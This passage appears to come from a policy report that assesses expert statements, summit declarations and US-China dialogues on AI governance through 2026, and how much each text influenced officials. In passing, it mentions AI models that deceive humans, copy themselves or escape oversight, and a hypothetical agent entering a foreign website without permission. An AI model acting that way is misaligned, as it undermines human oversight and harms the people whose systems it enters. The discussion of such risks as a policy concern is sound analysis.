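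A year later in Beijing, the delegates proposed a norm for advanced AI that "neither country should conduct cyber-attacks on the other's AI data centers or critical ..." (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement*, 2025).

This clause is fairly specific for an expert text, since it names the parties, the forbidden act and the targets. Negotiators would still have to decide whether stealing a model counts as an attack or as ordinary spying, and whether the clause protects an American company's data centre in a third country. They would also need a way to identify attackers. A complete ban helps less with that problem than it does with missiles, which inspectors can count, because investigators may never prove who sent a piece of malware. Other clauses are less specific. For example, the delegates wanted both countries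 to "jointly promote initiatives on AI safety red lines" but did not propose any red lines.

In the 2025 text, the delegates noted that the Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security" and does not match the way Americans use "AI security". Though not a recommendation, this is among the most practical material in the text because an official preparing for talks could use it immediately. Guest and colleagues had suggested that organizers create glossaries of key terms, partly because writing them gives experts something to cooperate on.

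The eight American delegates in 2025 came from fields such as finance, insurance, consulting and academia, and none worked for a leading AI developer. One represented a trade association for technology companies. The delegates recommended bringing AI companies into such dialogues. They also proposed a separate dialogue between leading laboratories and safety experts on loss of control.

### Citation, influence and coincidence

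Officials may cite an expert text that did not affect what they did, or write something similar without having read it. Evidence of influence would therefore have to show that they acted differently because of the text. Such evidence is scarce for all the texts above.

The strongest claim for IDAIS's influence comes from Zhang, one of its founders. In the FAR.AI announcement about Venice, he calls the statements "a critical and credible source of references" for many governments' policies and regulations, including China's. Zhang is well placed to know, but he has an interest in IDAIS appearing influential and does not name a policy that drew on the statements. Formal records can also make a text look more official than it is. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the Venice statement as "enacted" on 8 September 2024, although the statement is not binding.

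Some texts that appear to have influenced governments came too late to have done so. In late February 2024, a Chinese standards committee told providers of generative AI to be cautious about models that can deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. The passage, which Wasil and Durgin quote, resembles the Beijing red lines, but the scientists who agreed those red lines did not meet until March. The earlier Oxford statement could have contributed, but committee members could also have learned of these risks from published research.

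The same applies to a phrase in the chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) in Shanghai, which says that AI should always remain "under human control". The phrase would fit easily into an IDAIS statement, but the Chinese government had already used it in its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, shortly before the first IDAIS meeting.

Company policies can also influence the texts that experts agree on. Several AI companies have policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, a year before the Venice meeting. The Venice signers proposed similar thresholds and wrote that their approach built on these voluntary commitments. A company policy that resembles the Venice statement is therefore poor evidence that the statement influenced the company.

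The delegates' 2024 request for a Chinese AI safety institute is a more promising case. In February 2025, four months after the Washington meeting, China presented the China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to the British and American institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the association to an internationally connected group of policy entrepreneurs inside China, who wanted a body that could join global discussions after the Bletchley summit and the creation of the first institutes. Four months is also a short time to design such a body from scratch.

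Unofficial dialogues could still have played a part under that explanation, because they may be one way the entrepreneurs became internationally connected. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who signed the Beijing and Venice statements, described the new association at a public event in Paris in February 2025. If the meetings helped, it may have been because the people who attended took ideas home, and they might have taken home the same ideas without signing anything.

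The London statement has a different rival explanation. In May 2026, a month after the meeting, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that planned official talks with China would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, the same threat the London signers had warned of. But Anthropic had recently limited the release of its model Claude Mythos because of security concerns, which could have worried scientists and officials at the same time. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) treats that release as the reason to start talks and lists several other commentators who wanted them. With so many people calling for talks, it is unlikely that they depended on one statement, although it may have helped to reassure officials that Chinese and American scientists saw the problem in similar terms.

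The easiest use of the Singapore Consensus to trace is by its host government. Officials presented the first edition as a "living document", and the second edition builds on it. In their article, the IMDA officials also connect the first edition to the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. This shows that Singapore values the text, but a host promoting its own product is weaker evidence than a foreign ministry or company deciding to fund one of the priorities.

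### Do the signers already agree?

One objection to IDAIS and similar series is that they collect signatures from people who already agree. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that AI scientists and engineers disagree about whether and when powerful AI could threaten humanity, but the Venice and London statements contain no dissenting view. If nine in ten AI scientists would accept the Beijing statement, a randomly chosen group of 25 would accept it unanimously only about 7 per cent of the time. The 25 signatures must therefore be partly due to the choice of guests, persuasion at the meeting or the absence of people who declined to sign. A list of signers cannot show how much each of these mattered.

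The same people also appear repeatedly. Of the 33 Venice signers, 19 had signed at Oxford or in Beijing. Seven of the 14 steering committee members for the 2026 Singapore Consensus had signed at least one of the first three IDAIS statements. Because of this overlap, similar conclusions from the two series are not independent findings.

Chinese experts who sign a statement may believe less, or more, than it says. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* warns that prominent Chinese experts tend to avoid public views that conflict with Communist Party guidelines, and sometimes repeat a message they have been told to promote. A foreign government can still learn something from their signatures, which suggest that the Chinese authorities at least tolerate the statement.

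Fynn Heide, who later led the Safe AI Forum, answered part of this objection before it had much of a record to draw on. The 2023 guide he wrote with Guest and Aird openly advises organizers to choose people who are "keen to work with others to improve AI safety". Guest and colleagues wanted such a dialogue to help participants converge on safety measures and promote them at home, rather than to measure opinion among all AI scientists. They noted that similar networks of experts seem to have helped international cooperation on nuclear arms control. To keep a dialogue from favouring one country, they also recommended inviting people with diverse views of the other countries, rather than only hawks or only doves.

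Chatham House argues more broadly for texts by scientists, on the grounds that scientists have a record of progress on difficult global problems because they work from evidence. The history of Pugwash only partly supports this, because governments on one side of the Cold War chose and briefed many of the scientists.

The reply is convincing where the main division is between countries. In 2023, nobody could assume that senior Chinese and American scientists would accept the same red lines, even among people chosen because they worry about AI safety. The reply is less convincing when signers write as if for their whole field. The Venice statement, for example, begins its forecast of AI that surpasses human intelligence with the words "Experts agree". Organizers could reduce the problem with very little effort by publishing how many people they invited, how many came and how many of those chose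 not to sign.

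## The record of texts agreed by governments on AI

Governments met at four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026, and each summit produced a declaration. The host publishes a list of the countries that support the text, so anyone can see when a government declines, whereas people outside the room seldom find out when a scientist declines to sign a statement.

| Summit and text | Who endorsed it | Who stayed out | Wording on severe risks |
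|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023: Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | None of the countries attending | The most capable models could cause catastrophic harm |
| Seoul, May 2024: Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | China | Names specific dangers and plans thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025: Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China, with the EU and the African Union | The United States and Britain | Praises the earlier summits' work on safety, but sets no thresholds |
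| New Delhi, February 2026: AI Impact Summit Declaration | More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain | No leading AI power | Refers to secure and trustworthy AI, without a list of severe dangers |

### How the wording changed

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments accepted that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They didn't define such harm or promise to act if a developer built a model that might cause it. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, treat the declaration as a sign of shared concern because the United States and China both signed it. That is a fair reading, but signing required little of either government.

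Ministers in Seoul were more specific and named two dangers: models that help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, and models that escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves. They also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The Paris statement, issued nine months later, contains no such thresholds. The closest it comes is a sentence noting the voluntary commitments made at the earlier summits.

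The two governments that refused to sign the Paris text wanted different things. A British government spokesperson complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, although some observers suspected that Britain also wanted to stay close to Washington. The American government did not explain its refusal in detail, but Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his summit speech and, according to Siddiqui and colleagues, said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Underdal's law predicts a text that the least enthusiastic party can accept, but the French hosts gave up much of the earlier wording on risk and still did not get two of the most important signatures.

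A year later, the United States signed the New Delhi declaration, which favours voluntary measures led by industry and proposes a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. He could still endorse the declaration because it did not call for any government to accept outside governance.

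The wording may have weakened for several reasons, and four summits are too few to separate them. One possible reason is that more countries joined, although both the United States and China supported the strong wording at Bletchley, so their presence alone did not make such wording impossible. The hosts also chose different themes. Britain organized a summit on safety, while France and India wanted to discuss jobs, investment and access to AI as well. In addition, the American government changed in January 2025.

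The summits' most useful results were the work they commissioned and the further meetings they led to. Governments at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which has continued despite the change in wording. In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to connect their national AI safety institutes, and the resulting network first met in San Francisco that November. Each summit also led to another. Governments did not have to agree on what counts as catastrophic to do any of this, though they might not have commissioned the report without first admitting that the dangers could be serious.

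### Zhipu and the company commitments

China sent officials to the ministers' session in Seoul but did not join the ministers' statement, for reasons that remain unclear. Yet Zhipu, a Beijing company now also known as Z.ai, was among the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the same summit. It could do so because the British and South Korean hosts had put the companies' promises in a separate document, which each company signed for itself without formally needing any government's approval. The Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined later, along with the American companies Magic and Nvidia, bringing the total to 20.

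Siddiqui and colleagues see Zhipu's signature as a sign that Chinese companies were still willing to engage when their government held back. The separate document kept Zhipu in the arrangement, but the Chinese government had taken on no political responsibility for Zhipu's promises, whereas the governments that endorsed the Seoul statement could press their own companies to keep their promises.

The companies promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. Each framework was to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If a company could not stay below them, it would not develop or deploy the model. In March 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies, and all twelve had signed the commitments. xAI's policy was still a draft. The other eight signers,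 including Zhipu, had no published policy.

Twelve out of 20 is a respectable rate for a voluntary promise with no penalty for breaking it. But the Seoul commitments can explain at most nine of the twelve, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their policies before the summit. Since January 2026, a California law has also required large developers of advanced models to publish such frameworks, so later compliance is even harder to attribute to the commitments.

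Publishing a framework is also much easier than following one. The hardest promise, to stop development when safeguards fail, applies only if a company concludes that its own safeguards have failed, and the commitments gave no outside body the power to check. They did give critics promises to cite. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing detailed safety information. Google replied that it was keeping its promises, and no independent body could settle the dispute.

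### Geneva and the nuclear sentence

American and Chinese leaders have repeatedly announced agreement on AI without signing a joint text. Their officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) records that the meeting produced no decisions, deliverables or joint statement, as observers had expected. The Chinese delegation wanted Washington to relax its technology export limits and proposed considering joint research projects, which American officials had security reasons to resist.

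Each government published its own readout. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the readouts and notes that diplomats responsible for relations with North America led China's delegation, while the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American one. A joint statement would have had to omit or explain both complaints. Separate readouts let each government show its public that it had raised its grievances, and the two could still agree to keep talking.

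In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not sign a joint document, but each government put the commitment in writing. It appeared in the White House's account and in the Chinese government's summary, according to *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai.

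It is less clear whether the Geneva talks contributed to the nuclear understanding. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter on AI safety in China, describes it as a product of the talks. But Báo Gia Lai reported that the officials in Geneva did not appear to have discussed nuclear decisions. The meeting may still have helped by making AI a normal subject for the two governments, or the leaders' staffs may have prepared the sentence separately.

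The sentence also covers only the decision to launch, not the use of AI to detect an incoming attack or to advise the person who decides. According to the newsletter, Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Sun wants the two governments to add detailed methods for assessing risk and "red lines" that both can accept. These would be much harder to agree on than one sentence, because each government would have to reveal something about how its systems work.

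China has been more cautious about texts that others write. By June 2024, more than 50 governments supported an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI, but China had declined to join, according to China-US Focus. China did co-sponsor an American-led resolution on safe AI at the UN General Assembly in 2024. That resolution concerned civilian uses and sustainable development, and every country could claim a part in it.

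### From a "protocol" to an incident channel

The official talks lapsed after Geneva. When Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments again described the result differently. Bessent, the treasury secretary, spoke on television of a "protocol" on powerful models. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported. The White House had not yet formally announced the dialogue. Trump told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails while the two countries were competing, but that he wanted some.

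Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but the first session took place about four months later, in September. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, the session was part of the eighth round of economic and trade consultations. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the two sides. This moved AI from diplomats and security officials to tariff negotiators, who meet regularly and have direct access to both presidents but are used to trading concessions. Sheehan had warned against that kind of bargaining over safety, and Sun had suggested discussing chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere.

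Xi then visited Washington. On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). At the White House, Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Two days later, the two governments published accounts that matched almost word for word. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both. Each has one sentence on a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, one on the next exchange and one on a channel to communicate about incidents. Officials had almost certainly agreed on the wording in advance, though neither government presented it as a joint statement.

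The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with the next exchange "by" November, while China announced an "AI Dialogue" with the next exchange "in" November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that Trump had recently renamed artificial intelligence and that the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the new term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording". Bessent himself had called it the AI Dialogue earlier that week.

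The governments gained a channel and a date but no shared name, which could matter in practice. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but the Trump administration applies it to AI in general. An official who read "SI incidents" in the researchers' sense might conclude that an accident involving an ordinary model did not need reporting. Separate texts make it easier to leave such a difference unresolved, because neither government has to accept the other's term.

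The wording also leaves out how the channel would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government had publicly explained who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country first needs a system that requires its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. If a company's AI agent entered a foreign website without permission, the company might consider it a minor fault, while the foreign government might suspect an attack.

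### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that Bessent counted it among the trip's major achievements. Global Times (2026), which follows the state news agency Xinhua, describes the meeting but does not mention such an agreement.

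| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Spoken remarks by Bessent and Trump on 20 November | Official written reports on 19 November |
| Military AI | The leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions | No mention of an agreement |
| Human control in general | The remarks concern military uses | Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control at all times |
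| Safety rules | Trump said the two had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and both wanted moderate regulation | Xi called for more communication and coordination on safety risks, without a specific mechanism |
| Trump's position | The United States must stay ahead and will work with China on reasonable rules | Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence" |

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the US and Chinese leaders' agreement on military AI was not in any written statement released after their talks. The two leaders did issue a declaration with Vladimir Putin that day pledging a dialogue on nuclear risk, according to a headline summary published with EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

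The two accounts could both be true. Xi may have made his usual call for human control, which Bessent then described in military terms. Or the leaders may have agreed on something specific that China preferred not to publish. Outsiders can't tell which happened. This is the main difference from Lima, where each government confirmed the other's claim in writing.

Bessent's description is also ambiguous. He first said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision made with AI, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major" military actions. The second version might allow a drone to select a single target on its own, which the first would prohibit. The difference has practical consequences because the American defense secretary had announced a new command for autonomous warfare on 30 September (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Drafting a text would have forced the two governments to choose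 a version, or at least shown them that they disagreed. An oral understanding lets them avoid that argument, but it leaves officers in both countries with no text to apply.

Trump's claim about regulation is even harder to use. He told reporters that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but did not say what these would cover. The Chinese reports do not attribute that position to Xi. A Chinese official who wanted to follow up would first have to ask the Americans what Trump meant.

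### The November session

Neither government appears to have published an account of the dialogue session planned for November. Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A person close to the Chinese negotiators similarly told Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that the session would cover how to grade AI risks and which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*).

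The Taiwanese newspaper UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the US-China AI dialogue and placed the preparations within the trade consultations. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as planned for that month. As of 5 December, it was unclear whether officials had met. They may have postponed the session or held it without announcing it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and either government could announce a result there.

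Politics may be one reason for a delay. In September, Xiao (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University, argued in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the main obstacles were more political than technical. Xiao urged both governments to avoid new technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced tighter limits on remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. Xi still met Trump three days later, so this doesn't show that the restrictions delayed anything.

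A lack of common ground is a less convincing explanation. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 policy and company documents from the two countries, collected in April 2024. They found at least moderate overlap on every major risk category they tracked except privacy. The American documents included a Biden order on AI that Trump later revoked, so the overlap may be smaller under current policy. Still, both governments' plans for November included a discussion of serious incidents, and neither had to accept the other's general view of regulation to hold that discussion.

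The experts VOA consulted in October thought the session could succeed without a large agreement. They wanted the officials to exchange information about recent incidents, safety practices and risks. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, thought the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the dangers and what it can do about them at home. This is close to an input design run by the governments themselves. Its weakness is that the public, including AI companies in both countries, cannot tell whether it is working or even happening.

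### Global rules and the Manchester Compact

Trump also told the APEC leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he called for careful oversight of its "bad elements", VOA reported. In September, by contrast, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson described the UN as the main channel for global AI governance, while welcoming talks with Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The two governments can therefore discuss incidents with each other more easily than they can join the same worldwide agreement.

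On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office. The proposed compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

The G20 includes the United States and China and normally works by consensus, so either can block a clause. A sentence on human control looks achievable. Xi has asked for it repeatedly, and Bessent says that Trump accepts it for military decisions. Independent checks would require more from both governments, because they would have to let somebody outside a company examine its models and would have to decide whose findings to trust. Disclosure of incidents would require more than a sentence on human control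 but less than independent checks. Washington and Beijing have agreed in principle to warn each other, but telling the rest of the G20 would go further.

The British negotiators may have to choose between a compact that everybody signs and one that includes independent checks. Britain refused the Paris statement partly because it lacked practical clarity, so hosting a vaguer one would be awkward. They could put human control in a text for all G20 members and collect signatures for the other provisions separately, as the hosts in Seoul did with the company commitments. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, so stalled G20 talks could also delay rules that Parliament has the power to pass on its own.

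## The record of dialogues built to inform decisions on AI

Findings and options help an official only if she has a decision to make and receives them in time. Few organizers of AI dialogues have started from such a decision. The largest of these dialogues, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, contributes to a general review of digital policy. By contrast, the experts who drafted the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI wrote for a regulator that needed the text by a fixed date.

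### Six versions of one paragraph

The General Assembly created both the UN dialogue and a scientific panel on AI in resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. Costa Rica and Spain led eight months of negotiations. Every draft provided for a summary by the dialogue's co-chairs, but the negotiators kept changing what would follow it.

| Version (2025) | Planned result besides the co-chairs' summaries |
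|---|---|
| 19 March | None |
| 15 May | A declaration on AI governance that the General Assembly would adopt |
| 4 June | A chapter on AI in the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact |
| 24 June | A resolution on AI governance, adopted before that review |
| 17 July | A declaration negotiated by governments and open to endorsement by others, as an input to the review |
| 26 August (adopted) | "Common understandings on priority areas" that governments agree on in consultations, as an input to the review |

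The March draft of the UN General Assembly resolution provided for a dialogue that would only inform government decisions. The draft is described in *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* by CADE, a civil society project that follows digital policy. By 24 June, the draft provided for consultations on a separate resolution, and governments disagreed about this provision during the negotiations, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*.

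The July draft replaced the resolution with a declaration that companies and campaign groups could also have endorsed. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, circulated it as the final draft and gave governments until 1 p.m. the next day to object. At least one government presumably objected, because the Assembly adopted a different text five weeks later.

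The adopted version replaced "negotiations" with "consultations" and the declaration with "common understandings", and dropped the invitation to other groups to endorse the result. The Group of 77 (2025), which speaks for developing countries, said it had pressed for "a clear outcome for the dialogue". Under the compromise, governments still have to agree on common understandings, but the text doesn't fix their form or length.

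They are meant to inform the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, when it may also decide whether the dialogue and the panel continue. That is a real decision, but very different from a choice between methods of testing AI models. The resolution also excludes military AI, so the dialogue cannot discuss the subject on which Washington and Beijing have given different accounts.

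Governments wrote the resolution largely by themselves. *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025) reports that they invited civil society, academics and companies twice in eight months, for a couple of hours each time. The resulting dialogue was far more open than those closed talks.

### The first session in Geneva

Before the first session, the co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, spent six months consulting governments and other groups. They received more than 1,500 written submissions. Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent the largest share.

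In the submissions, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack the skills, computing power and institutions to develop or govern AI. Most other groups put safety first, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, a UN press release on EIN Presswire. Delegates negotiating a joint list of priorities would probably have put both in the same sentence, which would have hidden the difference between the groups.

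According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva for the dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 60 ministers took part. Estimates of total attendance range from 2,200 to more than 4,200 people.

López and Tammsaar released their 18-page summary on 8 September without needing any delegation's approval. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the May 2025 draft of the resolution would have required the co-chairs to consult governments and other groups on the summary. The adopted text only asks them to draft one.

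The co-chairs listed four areas of emerging convergence, which the United Nations has published as an extract:

- AI could do a great deal for development, provided that countries weigh its benefits against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so countries need sustained investment and cooperation.
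- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, deserve attention throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to connect existing efforts.

A government could accept all four sentences without changing anything at home. Nobody had a veto, so the least enthusiastic party cannot have used one to weaken them. But the co-chairs still had a reason to be cautious, because they needed every government to return for a second round.

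The third area also looks weaker when compared with what delegations said. Three legal scholars searched the published statements for *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) and found no reference to human rights in those of Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law explicitly. The omissions don't necessarily indicate opposition, since the speeches were short and the Group of 77 had joined the consensus on a resolution that lists human rights among the dialogue's topics. But a minister who read only the summary might expect negotiations on human rights to be easier than they will be. The scholars think universal access to the technology is the most likely subject for real commitments.

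The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes López and Tammsaar as noting differing views on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which are most of the issues governments would have to settle.

Observers gave the session mixed reviews. Several experts at a private meeting two weeks later called the result a glass half full, and more than one saw it as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract. Aneja and Gupta thought researchers and campaigners had already documented many of the harms under discussion, so governments now needed to act on the evidence rather than hear it again. They also criticized the absence of the United States, although it did send a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption and economic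 growth.

Campaigners who met in Geneva straight after the session asked for more openness about how written contributions shape the agenda, according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). There were 1,500 submissions and the summary is 18 pages long, so most contributors will not find their proposal in it. The co-chairs could publish a table that matches each main proposal to a passage in the summary or gives a reason for leaving it out.

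### From a summary to common understandings

The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. In October 2026, the Assembly's president appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as its co-chairs. Like their predecessors, they have to write a summary. They also have to get governments to agree on the common understandings, and the review comes about four months after the session.

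The new co-chairs must take the first summary into account, and they will need wording that governments accept on questions that López and Tammsaar could leave open. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) points out that including every country gives the process its legitimacy but also makes it harder to agree on more than the minimum every government will accept.

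The Assembly can vote if consensus fails. In February 2026 it appointed the members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. A vote on the common understandings would produce a text, but without the support of the United States, whose companies develop many of the most capable models.

Dialogues on technical subjects can avoid some of these problems. In Geneva, Costa Rica suggested a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) proposes that this include shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation and compatible ways of reporting incidents. Governments can adopt a common form for incident reports without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. A form would also be more useful to a regulator than a fifth area of convergence. Chatham House doesn't expect the process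 to constrain the United States or China, and sees its value mainly for other countries.

In February 2026 Cha co-hosted a meeting of diplomats, officials and experts. According to *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), the United Nations Foundation's account of the meeting, the dialogue's credibility depends on concrete outcomes, "even if incremental". The only visible use of the Geneva summary so far is as a starting point for the next round. It is too early to expect more, because the review it feeds into is nine months away.

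The process may also become less open as it gets closer to a text. In the resolution, governments asked the co-chairs to take contributions from other groups into account, but the consultations are between governments. Companies and campaigners who sent submissions in 2026 could be excluded from the consultations in 2027, as they were from the negotiations on the resolution.

### Scientific reports without recommendations

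Two international groups of scientists write reports for these meetings, and both decline to recommend policies. The older group writes the International AI Safety Report, which the governments at Bletchley commissioned. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a representative to an advisory panel. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that the independent experts had "full discretion" over the content.

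The nominees can therefore tell the authors that a passage is wrong or unclear, but they cannot delete it. Skipping government approval lets the authors publish every year, but their report lacks the endorsement that approval gives the IPCC's summaries. Bengio's team also issued two short updates in late 2025, because a yearly report on AI goes out of date quickly.

The International AI Safety Report is meant to inform the AI summits and the policies of participating countries. The summit governments asked for the report and were expecting it, but it had little visible effect on their declarations. The 2026 edition covers severe dangers at length, but the declaration from the New Delhi summit, held the same month the edition came out, contains no list of them.

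Better evidence of use comes from legislation. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a July 2026 meeting at which participants discussed California's law on advanced AI models. The law's rules on reporting incidents cover four categories of risk and draw on the international report and a report commissioned by the state. Legislators needed definitions for their bill. They might have chosen similar categories anyway, but a shared scientific source at least saved them from inventing their own.

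Participants at the same meeting also noted that the report's division of risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appears in Chinese AI law. If so, the report has given regulators in rival countries the same risk categories, which none of the summit declarations did. The claim needs checking because the published summary doesn't identify the speakers or the law they meant. The report's writers and the law's drafters could also have taken similar categories from the same earlier research.

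The UN's scientific panel is newer and covers a wider subject. The UN chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The panel first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the Geneva session. Its first full report is due in 2027.

The resolution requires the panel's reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs chose to make no recommendations, arguing that these would politicize the panel's work on evidence. The preliminary report states that the United States holds roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China roughly 15 per cent. It also finds that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles about every four to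 seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. It leaves ministers to decide whether to require outside testing.

That restraint keeps the panel out of arguments between governments, but it leaves much of the work of informing decisions undone. An options paper would use the same evidence to compare, say, compulsory testing with a duty to report incidents. The panel has planned a brief on how effective different governance instruments are, which could come close to this without recommending anything. For now, the panel's intended reader is the Global Dialogue itself. Delegates were expecting the report, and several of the July participants thought it had moved the UN discussion beyond capacity-building towards safety and security. No government has yet publicly attributed a particular rule to the report.

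The two reports describe similar risks, which some participants saw as a sign of convergence. The similarity is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems, because Bengio leads one group, co-chairs the other and helped found IDAIS.

### The independence of the UN panel

The panel's members serve in a personal capacity but keep their salaries and research grants. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026) that the panel has not shown how it manages these financial ties.

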